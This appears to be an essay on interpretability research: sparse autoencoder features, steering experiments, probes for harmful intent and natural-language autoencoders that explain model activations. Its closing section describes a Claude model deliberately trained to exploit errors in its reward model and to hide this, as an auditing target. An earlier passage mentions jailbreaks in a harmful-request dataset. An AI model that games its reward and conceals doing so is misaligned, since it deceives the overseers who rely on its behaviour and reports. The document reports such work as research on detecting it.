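A dictionary may learn a single "blue square" feature where later layers read colour and shape separately. Sparsity doesn't always favour the combined feature. If there are two groups of nine directions, with three active in each, separate features need 6 active at a time and combined features need 9, so the dictionary would learn the separate ones. But in both cases the network could be using either description, since it need not use the sparsest.

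**Leftovers from computation.** Suppose ten neurons each compute a ReLU of some multiple of x plus a constant, and the next step takes a weighted sum of their outputs to approximate x². Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space affects the result. The other nine are by-products, and a dictionary trained on the ten activations can't distinguish them from the one that matters. In a large layer that computes thousands of functions with overlapping sets of neurons, the by-products could even look interpretable, since they are active on inputs that involve the function they came from.

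The best reply is that a translation into human terms is useful even if it divides concepts differently than the network does. A person who wants to know which concepts a network represents may not care whether it stores "red square" or "red" and "square". They can work out the effect of redness on later layers from the effects of "red square" and "red circle". Some of the problems also seem fixable. For example, researchers can discard structure that the network ignores by checking whether each feature affects the output.

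Defenders of the argument reply that the raw neuron values also contain everything the network represents, yet nobody thinks they are a good description. They conclude that if researchers must look at later computation to find the right features, studying activations in isolation is not enough. This reply seems right to me about the network's own units, but it doesn't address whether a rough translation is useful.

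A reader's comment under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises a difficulty for interpreting weights instead of activations. Even if a researcher perfectly understands the weights of a classifier that sorts A from B, its safety still depends on what A and B are, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

The post's remedies are to guess the form of the network's computation in advance, to use information from several layers, or to break up the weights directly instead of the activations. Braun and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 showed that using later layers can make dictionaries less consistent across seeds, so knowing what the network does with its activations doesn't by itself determine a single list of features.

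### A natural latent in a random network

Natural latents describe the world rather than a network, so a dictionary feature may stand for a real concept that the network doesn't use.

A dictionary feature can track a natural latent in the data even if the network has learned nothing. In a made-up example, half of a collection of passages are in English and half in French, and each passage has two parts of 100 words. The language is a good natural latent over the two parts if they share nothing else. A feature of a network with random weights might fire on the word "the", which makes up roughly 5% of English text. If words occurred independently, an English part would lack "the" with a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Checking whether the feature fires anywhere in a part would then identify the language 99.7% of the time.

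This feature passes the two-halves check for redundancy almost perfectly in an untrained network. Passing the same check in a trained network would therefore show that the text contains the natural latent and that the activations preserve it. Running the check on a copy of the network with random weights would show how much of the result is due to training.

The theorem doesn't apply to a random network, because it requires agents whose predictions agree, and a random network's predictions match nobody's. To find out whether a trained network's predictions about the second part depend on the language through this feature, we have to change the feature and look at the output.

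### Changing a feature and watching the output

An intervention can show that the network ignores a feature. In the x² example, moving the activation along any of the nine unused directions doesn't change the output. But a change in the output doesn't show that a feature is a natural unit. A random direction in ten dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.25 with the one the network uses, so moving along it would have about a quarter of the effect. Steering experiments therefore need random directions as a control.

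Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the main demonstrations of Templeton and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, using public sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. They counted a feature as representing a concept only if it fired when the concept appeared in the input and changing the feature changed the concept's role in the output.

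A coffee feature in layer 18 fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, although it missed "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema". Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. When the team amplified the feature, the model wrote about coffee instead. When they suppressed it in a sentence about a Brazilian crop, coffee disappeared from the continuation. Features for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also behaved as their explanations predicted.

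Other features had effects that matched where they fired but not what their explanations described:

| Automatic explanation | Where it fired | Effect of suppressing it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | "Exposure" in any sense, including photography | Less about exposure, in photography as well |
| References to coffee (layer 29) | "Coffee" and "coffin" | "Casket" in place of "coffin" |

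The second feature appears to represent the spelling fragment "coff" rather than the concept of coffee. The intervention confirms that the network uses the feature, so it belongs to the model. The two kinds of evidence can also correct each other. Here, the explanation came from examples of where the feature fires, and steering revealed what that explanation had missed.

Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers. Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and steering in late layers often did little. The strength that worked varied from 2 for coffee to 15 for lists, and they had trouble telling apart features with similar themes. They chose their examples to show that problems exist, so the results don't indicate how common the problems are. A feature that steers only within a narrow range of strengths is less useful as a control, but the narrow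 range is weak evidence about whether the concept behind the feature is shared. The network may represent coffee well and still respond badly to activations it would never produce itself.

### Dictionary features against plain probes

Steering examples don't show whether dictionary features do anything better than simpler tools. Smith and colleagues tested this in 2025 on detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals). They expected classifiers built on a few dictionary features to work better on the new data, because a classifier limited to a few genuine concepts should be less able to rely on accidental cues.

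Contrary to the prediction, an ordinary linear probe on the activations generalized better than the dictionary features, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the new data. The best single dictionary feature couldn't fit even the training examples. Classifiers with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the dictionary further on chat text closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations also lost 0.04 to 0.05 AUROC on the new data, so the dictionary failed to capture some relevant information.

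Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and the dictionary may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some. The test also assumes that classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, which could be false even for a perfect dictionary. The result therefore isn't decisive against dictionaries, but it counts against the assumption that each natural latent gets its own unit. Harmfulness is a reasonable candidate for a natural latent, and the network evidently encodes it in a form that carries over to unfamiliar requests, yet no single feature captured it.

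Dictionaries did help to clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples fired on question marks, which were a useful cue because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this before training the probe, which probably improved it. They point out that a dictionary for a different model could serve the same purpose, since the aim is to learn about the dataset. This success is therefore an example of features describing the data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without dictionaries could spot accidental cues and poor-quality data similarly well.

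DeepMind's team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders after this and similar results elsewhere. They kept the method as one tool among others and still expected it to help explore unexplained behaviour.

### Dense features

Other features look like artefacts because they fire on a large share of all tokens. Smith and colleagues found such dense features in both TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries and often couldn't interpret them. A penalty on the average number of active features doesn't discourage them, because one feature that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 features that each fire on 0.1%. When the team added a penalty on the square of each feature's frequency, the features that fired on more than about 10% of tokens largely disappeared, and reconstruction got slightly worse.

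*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping dense features. These features tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. When the team removed the subspace they span and trained a new dictionary on what was left, few new dense features appeared. If the training method had produced them, they should have come back. The team also assigned roles to many of them, such as tracking a token's position, marking parts of speech or adjusting how confident the next prediction is.

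The removal experiment shows that dense features come from the activations, but not that the network uses them. Roles that involve the output, such as adjusting confidence, are better evidence of use. Most of these roles concern the network's own bookkeeping, so the features could belong to the model without being natural latents over two halves of a text. A frequency penalty would discourage such features, but like the ordinary sparsity penalty, it would also discourage a feature for English in a mostly English corpus. Researchers who remove dense features to tidy a dictionary may therefore lose some of the concepts they hoped to find.

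### Explanations as the code

Dictionary features get their descriptions only after training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead train an autoencoder that uses a text description as its code. One language model, the verbaliser, converts an activation into a few short paragraphs, and another, the reconstructor, converts the paragraphs back into an activation. The team, at Anthropic, trained both models with reinforcement learning to make the reconstruction accurate. On several Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

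At first sight this is strong evidence that human concepts fit a network's activations, since ordinary prose carries most of the information in them. Two checks support this. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the accuracy only slightly, so the information isn't encoded in the exact wording. Editing the text also changed the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the team rewrote the explanation to mention a mouse, converted both versions into activations and steered the model with the difference. It stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, though only about half the attempts worked cleanly.

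However, the explanations are often wrong in detail. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity and 24% of claims about finer details. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were false.

The objective doesn't require readable text. The verbaliser and reconstructor first train on summaries in which another Claude model guesses what a language model would be attending to at that point in the text. In early runs without this initial training, the text sometimes became nonsense while the reconstruction improved.

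A follow-up experiment on Qwen2.5-7B tested how much these guesses matter. Adding the sentence that Carthage must be destroyed to every guess had no lasting effect, since training removed it within 100 steps. False guesses were another matter. When Claude wrote deliberately untrue statements about each text, the resulting autoencoder ended up almost as accurate as one that started from sensible guesses:

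| | Sensible guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before reinforcement learning | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained after it | 70% | 68% |
| True claims before it | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Accurate reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that the explanation is true. This is partly because even the false guesses usually quoted the last token correctly, and the last token matters most. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each guess reached 67%. These figures may not apply to larger models, because the experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, and even its sensible version produced far fewer true claims than the one for Opus 4.6.

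Like Alice and Bob, the two Qwen autoencoders succeed almost equally but give different accounts. The natural latent theorem allows this because it identifies a variable only up to relabelling. If the verbaliser wrote "Portuguese fishing villages" whenever a text was about Latin American textiles, the phrase would still carry the information about the topic, and the reconstructor could learn to decode it. Whether the words are true depends on the labels, which came from the training guesses. This dependence closely resembles Brzozowski and Chung's finding about shared starting points, since in both cases the result reflects where training began.

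Natural language autoencoders have nonetheless done well on a practical test where dictionaries didn't. Anthropic's researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in the model that scored its answers, and to hide this. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could work out the underlying cause of the model's behaviour without seeing training data. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what linked them. The verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its explanations of the scheme may have come from its own weights as well as from the activation. To separate these two sources, a researcher could start the verbaliser from a model that had never learned about the scheme and see whether its explanations still mentioned it.
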